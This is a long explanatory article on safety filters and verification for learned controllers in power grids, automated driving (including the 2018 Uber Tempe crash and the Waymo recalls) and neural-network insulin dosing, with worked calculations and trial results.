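The shield increased the learned policy's survival time by about 14 percent in normal conditions and tripled it after an outage. Random actions with the shield did worse than the learned policy alone, so safety rules cannot replace a competent controller. In the two-level version, the network proposes broader goals and a separate layer carries them out. This version needed the shield about once every four runs, compared with 24 times per run for the ordinary policy.

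With a power line out of service, peak load under the shielded policy averaged 114 percent of capacity, even though Malik describes the shield as a hard guarantee. A likely reason is that the outage had already overloaded other lines. In that case, blocking the network's action leaves those lines overloaded, and the shield has no safe action to substitute.

The results on a much larger grid are inconclusive, because every version, including the policy with no shield, survived all 200 steps. The paper is also visibly unfinished. It still contains an instruction to replace its charts, and in one place it describes the shield as searching for the closest safe action rather than doing nothing. Others need to reproduce its figures before anyone relies on them. The shield also mainly checks line loads, so a similar one would probably have missed the rising voltage in the Iberian collapse, where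 lightly loaded lines were part of the problem.

### When no safe command is left

The last row of the braking table shows the same difficulty. At 10 metres, the rule requires more braking than the car can produce. The filter can only brake as hard as possible, which will be enough only if the model was pessimistic.

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a safe command exists when there is a single safety rule. The test adds up the most that each actuator (a brake, motor or control surface) can contribute and compares the total with what the rule requires. If three control surfaces can contribute 4, 3 and 2 units and the rule requires 8, a safe command exists. If the first surface jams at 1, the total falls to 6 and no safe command exists.

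If *h* is poorly chosen, the filter may approve a series of commands that each pass this test but lead to a state where no available command can keep the system safe. A well-chosen *h* is supposed to prevent this by accounting for everything the equipment can do in future.

The filter also has to find a safe command in time. General-purpose solvers improve an answer until it is accurate enough, and engineers cannot easily tell in advance how long that will take. If a solver returns nothing, engineers may not know whether it failed or no safe command exists. Autenrieb and colleagues' method needs at most as many passes as there are actuators, if the network's command is within the actuators' limits. A final check then verifies that the resulting command is safe, verifies that no safe command exists, or leaves the case unresolved. The researchers claim a limit only on the number of calculation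 steps, because the time each step takes depends on the hardware.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues, filters took between 1.3 and 27.9 milliseconds per command on average. The slowest could not keep up with a controller that issues a command every 20 milliseconds, and any filter can occasionally take much longer than its average.

### Wrong models and false readings

On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, so it would need 24.5 metres to stop from 14 metres per second. If *α* is 2, the filter first commands braking at a gap of 21 metres, which is too late to avoid a collision. If *α* is 0.5, it starts at 42 metres and never commands more than about 3.6 metres per second every second, which the brakes can deliver even on the wet road. A more cautious setting can therefore make up for some error in the model, but nobody can tell how cautious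 it must be without knowing how large the error is.

Engineers can also add an explicit margin. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses this step-by-step version of the rule:

predicted *h* at the next step − *c* ≥ (1 − *γ*) × *h* now

The margin *c* covers the difference between the model and reality, and *γ* is the largest fraction by which *h* may fall in one step. Suppose the car with 16 metres to spare is controlled in steps of a tenth of a second, with *γ* set to 0.05. Adding a margin of 20 centimetres per step then raises the required braking from about 3 to 4 metres per second squared.

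A margin of this size does not help if the readings are false. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow by pitching the aircraft down, according to the official Australian investigation, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reports, but it threw almost everyone without a seatbelt to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured.

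The computers ran conventional software, not a neural network. Investigators traced the accident to a limitation in the algorithm. In a very specific situation, repeated false readings from a single unit could cause a nose-down command. The manufacturer redesigned the algorithm. As with Spain's overvoltage relays, readable rules helped investigators afterwards but did not prevent the accident.

*Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that classical filters implicitly assume full perception of the surroundings. A filter that relies on the same camera-based vision network as the controller will miss the same obstacles. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, therefore requires that the checker and the controller fail independently. The survey also recommends checking how old the readings are. A car approaching an obstacle at 14 metres per second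 is 2.8 metres closer to it than a 0.2-second-old reading shows.

### What caution costs

Kim and colleagues compared three backup-based filters in a simulated corridor. A robot has to reach the far end while a faster obstacle, as wide as the corridor, repeatedly sweeps through it. The only refuge is a pocket in the side wall, so the backup manoeuvre is to drive there and wait.

| Filter | Share of time the original controller was in charge | Reached the goal |
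|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes |

All three filters kept the robot safe, but two of them sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Those two check whether the robot could retreat almost immediately if it followed the next command. The third, gatekeeper, also checks whether the robot could retreat later, after up to ten seconds of progress, so it identified times when the robot could safely continue.

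When a filter intervenes unnecessarily, a robot wastes a trip. In a simulated motorway test, the same two filters made a car change lanes when its own lane was clear, and an unnecessary manoeuvre on a real road creates risks. An aircraft or a power grid has no safe place to wait.

### Rules inside the network, and repairs to it

*Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that builds the safety rule into the network itself. The final layer changes any command that breaks the rule to one that satisfies it. Training takes this correction into account, and a second network learns how strict the rule should be in each state. In one simulation, the design met every constraint at a lower cost than a separate filter with fixed settings, while an ordinary network trained with penalties broke some of the constraints. The design still needs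 a valid *h*, and the evidence for it comes from simulations. Because the network and the checker are no longer separate, a fault in the computer that runs them would affect both.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, repair a controller before anyone uses it. Blocking the command that would cause a collision can come too late, because the car may have been going too fast for several steps already. Retraining may fix that fault and create others. Their method, ReachECO, looks for the earlier decision instead:

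1. Divide the possible states into cells, with one command for each cell.
2. Calculate every state that the system could reach, one step at a time.
3. If an unsafe state is among them, try other commands at the step before it. If none of them works, go back another step.
4. Change the commands in the affected cells only, and check the whole system again.

The researchers applied the method to five learned cruise controllers. All five then passed verification over an unlimited time horizon, and their average reward rose. When the researchers gave the method only a definition of a collision and full braking as the one alternative command, it took 19 seconds on average. A rival method that retrained the controllers with the same information made none of them fully safe in tests.

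Another controller from Kresse and colleagues, for a simulated car, had completed 1,000 test runs without an unsafe event but failed verification. The controller passed after ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. They could not tell whether the test runs had missed a rare failure or the verification was too cautious and the original controller was already safe.

Like a filter, ReachECO depends on a model of the car, and it works only on controllers that give one fixed command per cell. The team tested it in systems with few variables, on a type of network that converts exactly into a digital circuit. They consider scaling up the most important remaining challenge, and a transmission grid with hundreds of buses is much larger than the systems they tested.

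## Automated driving, from the Tempe crash to cars with no driver

A safety filter can correct a network's command within one control cycle. But in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, written rules held back a test car's emergency braking for a full second, and the car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Newsday (2023) calls it the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

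The car was a Volvo that a division of Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, obtained the car's logs and its video of the operator.

### The last six seconds

It was 9:58 p.m., and the road was dry and lit, with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h) and no crosswalk nearby. The car's radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. This table follows the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

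| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Not moving |
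| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, which started the one-second delay. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

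### Learned perception and written rules

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB says such systems rely on machine learning but does not list which parts of this one were neural networks. Developers usually use a trained network to sort objects into vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, so the changing labels were probably a network's errors.

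Those errors need not have been fatal, because something moving towards a car's lane is a hazard whatever it is. To detect movement, the software has to compare at least two positions. Suppose a person is 7 metres from the lane and, one second later, 5.6 metres from it. She is moving towards it at 1.4 metres per second, so she will reach it in another four seconds. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label, which left only one position, too few to calculate a speed.

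Other rules then predicted the object's path from its label. The software treated an "other" object as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. Even a correct label might not have been enough to predict that she would cross, because the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing. It could predict a crossing only by observing her continuously as a pedestrian.

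The braking rules defined an emergency as any situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for increasing braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had it wait one second while the software rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. No alert sounded during that second. Afterwards, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

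The log allows a rough estimate of the effect of these rules. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software registered the emergency.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact (mph) |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 |
| Immediate braking within both limits | about 35 |
| The same, but with braking allowed to build up four times as fast | about 23 |
| Immediate full braking, at about 9 m/s² | 0 (stops just short) |

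The last row is optimistic because real brakes take a moment to reach full force. The estimate still suggests that the one-second delay did less harm than the limit on how fast braking could build up. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised that limit to 20.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, which might have acted as a simple safety filter. Uber had it switch off whenever the automated system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path across the road. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

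Investigators could trace the failure this closely because the system recorded a label and a predicted path at every step, and people had written the rules connecting the two. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact.

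### Whether the operator could have stopped the car

The road curved before the crash site, so even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg when the radar detected her. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from her. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time.

This figure looks slightly too strict. It seems to come from subtracting the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before impact, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would at constant speed. The car needed about 70 feet to stop, which leaves 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds at 44 miles per hour.

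Either way, an attentive operator would have had a good chance. Liang and colleagues calculate that operators took an average of 1.14 seconds to respond in the handovers the manufacturers reported. But the Tempe operator got no alert until it was too late, so she would have had to see the pedestrian and notice that the car was not slowing down.

### What the takeover experiments measure

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer, often reading or using a phone, sits in a simulator that drives itself. An obstacle appears, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane, and an alarm usually sounds. Researchers commonly count a response once the driver presses the brake pedal by more than 10 percent or turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees.

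The 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled had 4,556 participants, and only five of the studies used a real car. The most reliable comparisons come from pairs of conditions within the same study, where only one thing differed:

| Condition | Change in average response (s) |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 |
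| Receiving an alert at all | −0.58 |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 |
| Alert with sound instead of a visual one only | −1.41 |

The figures for traffic and sound each rest on five studies or fewer. The effect of practice is a problem for anyone relying on a human backup, because volunteers in a study may take over several times in an hour, while the owner of a good automated car may go months without doing so. Conditions that slow the average driver also make response times vary more between drivers. Across the studies, the correlation between the average response time and its standard deviation was 0.82.

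Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that participants know they are in an experiment and that the analysis measured how fast people took over but not how well they did so.

These experiments mostly measure how quickly a person responds to a signal, but the Tempe operator's job was to watch for a failure that might come without one. People do this badly, and they get worse as the automation improves, because they stop looking closely at a system that rarely fails. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

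The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, on the same stretch of road where Herzberg died 23 minutes later.

Uber had made this more likely. Its test cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, the company gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video. The few reviews it did, usually after a report of a possible violation, caught 18 operators using phones in less than a year. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several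 seconds.

### Who the prosecutors charged

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed four contributing factors: Uber's weak risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors treated Uber and the person in the driver's seat very differently. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. In her one-page letter, she gave no reasons for that conclusion but recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

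Prosecutors then charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday, the authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a second phone. They argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, but the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

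*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early news reports blamed the operators for shutting off cooling pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which the operators needed to know.

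The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. The operator had control because she could brake at any time, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had enough time if she had been watching. But she had no say over the rules that made her the last safeguard. Engineers and managers had delayed the braking, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second operator, and none of them faced charges. Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash.

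### What remote staff can do

A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat has no human driver who could help or be blamed. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States and employs remote staff. Waymo explains in *Fleet response* (2024) that a car can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through the car's cameras and answers it or suggests a path. The software stays in control of the car and does not have to follow the suggestion.

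This arrangement suits a car that has stopped at a blocked road. It is too slow for an emergency like the one in Tempe, where the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. In urgent situations, drivers in the takeover studies needed 2.25 seconds on average to take over, and they were already in the car. If a remote person was already watching and responded as quickly, and sending the video and the command added 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour would cover 49 metres before the command reached it.

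Remote help also depends on the car sending a request. If the software misreads the scene and detects nothing unusual, it doesn't send one. This appears to have happened in some recent failures where a person would have had plenty of time to intervene.

### Three failures and their corrections

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop signs. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) gives the number of cars as 3,067. In a software recall, the company sends the cars an update, without bringing them back to a garage, and reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

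The update does not seem to have solved the problem. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which date Waymo said every car had the new software. This shows that correcting whatever cause Waymo's engineers had identified was not enough. The update may still have had some effect, because the period after it was long and people were by then looking out for violations. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

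Two more recalls followed on 19 November 2026. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it covered all 4,488 cars in the fleet. An update for this problem was apparently already in place.

The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 cases in which a car entered one. Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the cars from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing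 traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

Waymo describes the fault as "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. This description doesn't explain why the cars did so. In late November the company was still developing a remedy and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. Such a restriction works even if nobody has found the cause.

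### When one network does the whole task

The Tempe system worked in stages, so investigators could see that it had classified Herzberg as a stationary bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. Some developers now train a single end-to-end network that turns camera images into driving commands. Tesla said in its 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that one such network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets.

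If a car with an end-to-end network hit someone, its log could contain the images and the commands with only unlabelled numbers in between. Investigators could still learn which conditions mattered by changing the recording, for instance by removing the bicycle or brightening the street, and replaying it to see when the network started to brake. But they would not find a rule about discarding an object's history that engineers could delete. Engineers usually correct such a fault by retraining the network with more examples of the situation, which may alter its behaviour elsewhere.

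Developers can also train the network to output labelled objects alongside its commands. Those labels help only if the commands depend on them, and the same difficulty applies to explanations of networks in general.

There is also a case for the single network. In Tempe, much of the trouble arose where one stage passed its results to the next, because changing an object's label erased information about its movement that the sensors had collected. A network trained on whole scenes has no such boundary between stages. It may still learn an equally harmful behavior, and engineers would have to discover it by testing.

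### How many miles a proof needs

Testing on the road runs into a problem of numbers. Suppose a car has a fatal crash at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*r* × *n*)

To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *r*, testers need this chance to be no more than 5 percent. Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, *r* × *n* has to be at least 3, which gives:

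miles needed without a fatal crash = 3 / *r*

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. The table extends the calculation to stricter targets. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drives 150 miles a day.

| Target | Miles without a fatal crash | Time for the fleet |
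|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 275 million | 1.1 years |
| Twice as safe | 550 million | 2.2 years |
| Ten times as safe | 2.75 billion | 11 years |

If one fatal crash occurs during testing, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7, and meeting the first target would take about 435 million miles. Testers also have to decide beforehand which crashes count, since the robotaxi may not be at fault, as when a speeding driver hits one waiting at a red light.

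By this formula, Uber's driving in Tempe had established little about its cars' death rate. The cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Even if no one had died on those trips, this would have ruled out only death rates above one per 187,000 miles, about 490 times the human rate.

Waymo has driven much further, reporting 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At its present size, it may since have passed 275 million. An average human driver would have about a one-in-four chance of covering the first 127 million miles without a fatal crash, so that distance alone would prove little about deaths. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo updates its software far more often than once a year. As with retrained grid controllers, nobody can say exactly how much of the earlier evidence applies to a new version.

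The same arithmetic applies to a single kind of mistake, such as passing a stopped school bus. Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars now pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000.

### The evidence that driverless cars are safer

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so studies can measure them with far fewer miles, and the injury results strongly favour driverless cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 and uses human drivers in the same cities as the benchmark. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes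 causing serious injury or death, although that figure is less certain because such crashes are rare.

A fair comparison is difficult because the researchers work for Waymo and human drivers do not report every minor crash. Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they also reflect who was at fault. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), by a team from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, uses these claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims, whereas human drivers would be expected to cause about 26. If the cars were no safer than people, the chance of seeing two or fewer claims would be about two in a billion.

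Bias in the comparison could explain part of a gap that large, but hardly all of it. It is also doubtful that a person in the driver's seat would make the cars safer, because people tend to stop paying attention when they supervise a car that almost never fails. The injury rate can be low despite the failures that led to the recalls, because driving past a school bus or into a closed lane usually injures nobody. Both studies also end before November 2025, when Waymo opened its freeway service to the public, so they contain little evidence about freeways, where its cars entered closed lanes.

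## Neural networks that dose insulin

An insulin overdose typically takes an hour or more to become dangerous, whereas a robotaxi can hit someone within seconds of a wrong command. Someone who is awake and knows about the overdose would have plenty of time to respond, but an automated system also doses people while they sleep. Neural networks have dosed insulin for patients in only a few small trials.

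### Sensor, algorithm and pump

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they need to take it for life. Too little leaves glucose high, and too much can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump injects it. The cycle commonly repeats every five minutes. Most systems on sale predict glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, and nearly all still need the user to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. People often misjudge or omit these entries, as *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out, so researchers want systems that work without them.

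Many systems use model predictive control. The algorithm uses equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin to simulate the effects of different series of doses. It picks the series with the best predicted result, gives only the first dose, and starts again five minutes later.

Conventional insulin-dosing systems work well, so a neural network has to compete with an effective alternative. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites an analysis of 65 randomised trials in which automated delivery increased the time patients' glucose stayed in the target range by almost 12 percentage points, or 2.8 hours a day.

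### A six-unit mistake at night

In a simulation described in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, two conventional algorithms each gave about 6 units of insulin for a meal with 75 grams of carbohydrate. A controller that mistakenly detected such a meal while a person was asleep could inject the same dose.

Insulin injected under the skin acts most strongly after about 60 minutes, according to Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*. A simple curve with its peak at that time gives the share of the dose that has acted after *t* minutes:

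share = 1 − (1 + *t*/60) × *e*^(−*t*/60)

In the table, glucose starts at 150 mg/dL and each unit of insulin eventually lowers it by 40 mg/dL, though the actual drop varies widely between people.

| Minutes after the dose | Share that has acted | Glucose (mg/dL) | Carbohydrate needed to offset the rest (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 150 | 75 |
| 15 | 3% | 144 | 73 |
| 30 | 9% | 128 | 68 |
| 60 | 26% | 87 | 55 |
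| 71 | 33% | 70 | 50 |
| 83 | 40% | 53 | 45 |

After half an hour, the fall in glucose is large enough to distinguish from ordinary sensor error. The person then has about 40 minutes before glucose leaves the target range. Eating takes only a few minutes, but someone who sleeps through the alarm will not eat.

The controller can't remove insulin it has already delivered, either. When glucose reaches 70, two-thirds of the insulin has yet to act. Glucose would fall more slowly than the table shows, because the pump can stop its background insulin and the body releases some stored glucose. But pausing the pump is safe for only a few hours, since a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin becomes dangerously ill. Some experimental pumps also carry glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. These pumps could correct an overdose without waking anyone, but they are more complicated, and glucagon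 is difficult to keep stable.

### The University of Virginia trial

Researchers at the University of Virginia ran what their director, Boris Kovatchev, calls the first clinical trial of an artificial pancreas in which a trained neural network delivered insulin automatically. They trained the network on records of how an experimental model predictive controller behaved. The trial tested whether the network could do the same job as the controller. The network did not learn further during the trial, as Kovatchev explains in Consultant360's *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*.

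Fifteen adults spent 20 hours in a hotel with each controller, in random order. The comparison covered 18 of those hours, according to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. Meals and activities were the same both times, and staff supervised the participants.

*Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that glucose was in the target range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the original, a difference of about 11 minutes over 18 hours. The network needed a sixth of the computing, which matters for an insulin pump with a small processor. The researchers described the network as safe but said it needed more research before patients could use it.

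The registry entry describes the trial as a pilot too small to test formally whether the network was as good as the original. It was even less suited to finding rare failures. Fifteen people used the network for 18 hours each, or 270 hours in total. By the rule for robotaxi miles, 270 hours without a dangerous failure would rule out only rates above one per 90 hours, or about 97 a year for each user. Ruling out more than one per user every ten years would take 30 person-years without a failure. Thirty people could provide that in a year, but a product with 100,000 users could still cause up to 10,000 dangerous failures a year if each user had one every ten years.

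The study conditions also made failures less likely. The researchers excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the previous year, and all the participants were already using an automated system. Fixed meals and activities made the comparison fair, but left out the missed meals and unplanned exercise that occur at home.

### From a hotel to ordinary life

*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025) reports a later UVA pilot that tested a smaller network at home. Six adults used it for one week and their usual care for another. The system, AIDANET, can work without meal entries. Glucose was in range 66.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.3 percent under usual care, and there were no serious adverse events. With six people, a difference of three points could easily be due to chance. Participants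 spent about 1.6 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL, or 23 minutes a day.

This network takes up 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500 for the previous version, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. At four bytes per parameter, it would have fewer than 3,000 parameters. As with ACAS Xu, engineers can check the compressed version against the original.

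On past data, 99 percent of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original's. At 12.5 grams per unit, that is less than half a gram of carbohydrate. The two never differed when glucose was below 70, where a wrong dose would be most dangerous. This comparison is stronger evidence about the network than a week of testing with six people, but it doesn't show how large the differences were in the remaining 1 percent of doses. At 288 doses a day, about three would fall in that 1 percent. The comparison also covers only situations in the data, and it cannot reveal mistakes that the network shares with the original.

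UVA is now moving beyond imitation with a trial that adds doses chosen by a component trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers plan to enrol 16 people, who will use the system in a hotel and then at home for a week. Each participant needs a companion who knows how to treat severe low glucose and who lives with them or about 30 minutes away, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*. In the example above, a companion who set out at the first clear sign of trouble would arrive about an hour after the dose, with glucose still in range. UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* advertises a similar study lasting about nine weeks, mostly at home.

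Full automation may not require a neural network. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a study of 16 adolescents at a residential camp who used open-source software with written rules. Average time in range was between 80 and 83 percent in all three modes, including one without meal announcements, and there were no serious adverse events. A camp is an easier setting than ordinary life, so these figures are not directly comparable with AIDANET's.

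### Virtual patients outside the training data

Researchers cannot ethically give people bad sensor readings or surprise overdoses to test a controller, so they use simulated patients. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight training methods meant to keep a controller within safety limits. They trained each controller on one simulated patient from its age group, then tested it on nine others who absorbed insulin at different rates or responded to it differently.

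Seven of the eight methods kept the training patient's glucose in range 83 to 89 percent of the time, but only 74 to 78 percent of the time with new patients, a loss of roughly ten points, or about 2.4 hours a day. The eighth method performed badly with every patient. Training on one patient is a harsh test, and a manufacturer would use many more. The simulated controllers also only recommended meal doses and snacks, which the patient might not accept. Still, the experiment shows that a controller can meet its safety limits throughout training and then break them with a patient it was not trained on.

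The researchers then added a safety filter. A second neural network predicts glucose up to two hours ahead for each likely action, and the filter discourages any action for which the prediction drops below 80 mg/dL. The danger limit is 70, so this leaves a margin of 10 for error:

filter threshold = danger limit + allowed prediction error

If the glucose prediction is more than 10 mg/dL too high at most 1 percent of the time, an action that passes the filter has at least a 99 percent chance of keeping glucose above 70 mg/dL over the predicted period. With one decision every five minutes, the system could still fail nearly three times a day.

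The filter raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for two of the methods in type 2 diabetes with a pump, and by between 3 and 8 points for most methods in type 1. It did better than a filter with fixed rules, which often made glucose control worse. The fixed rules gave extra insulin for high glucose, overshot, then recommended food for the resulting low, which caused another high. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the researchers switched off the predictive filter's predictions because sensor noise made it overreact. They also warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress may make the predictions wrong.

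Zhang, Han and colleagues focused on equipment faults. In their system, a neural network predicts glucose and a conventional planning program uses the predictions to choose a dose. They tested it on ten virtual patients and reported results separately for the 20% of patients who spent the most time with glucose below 70 mg/dL.

| Condition | Time in range, average | Time below 70, average | Time below 70, worst fifth |
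|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Random sensor errors of about 10 mg/dL | 77.6% | | 30.5% |
| 5% of sensor readings missing | 72.3% | 9.2% | 37.4% |
| Doses delayed by five minutes | 72.7% | 8.6% | 34.0% |
| Random errors in doses | 72.6% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Unannounced 90 g meal | 63.8% | 6.9% | 20.6% |

With noisy readings, the average time in range did not change, but the worst-off patients' time with low glucose rose from 2.6 to 7.3 hours a day. A trial that reported only averages would not have shown this increase. About 14 readings a day were missing, scattered at random, whereas a sensor that comes loose may send nothing for hours.

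A separate safety layer limited the size of each dose and how much it could differ from the last one. In the run that the researchers analysed, the planner proposed a dose every five minutes, and the layer changed every one, by an average of 1.7 units. That is more than a quarter of the insulin for the 75-gram meal. Either the limits were too tight or the planner's proposals were poor. The layer also applied the same limits to every patient and did not predict glucose, so a dose could be within the limits and still be too much for a person who is sensitive to insulin.

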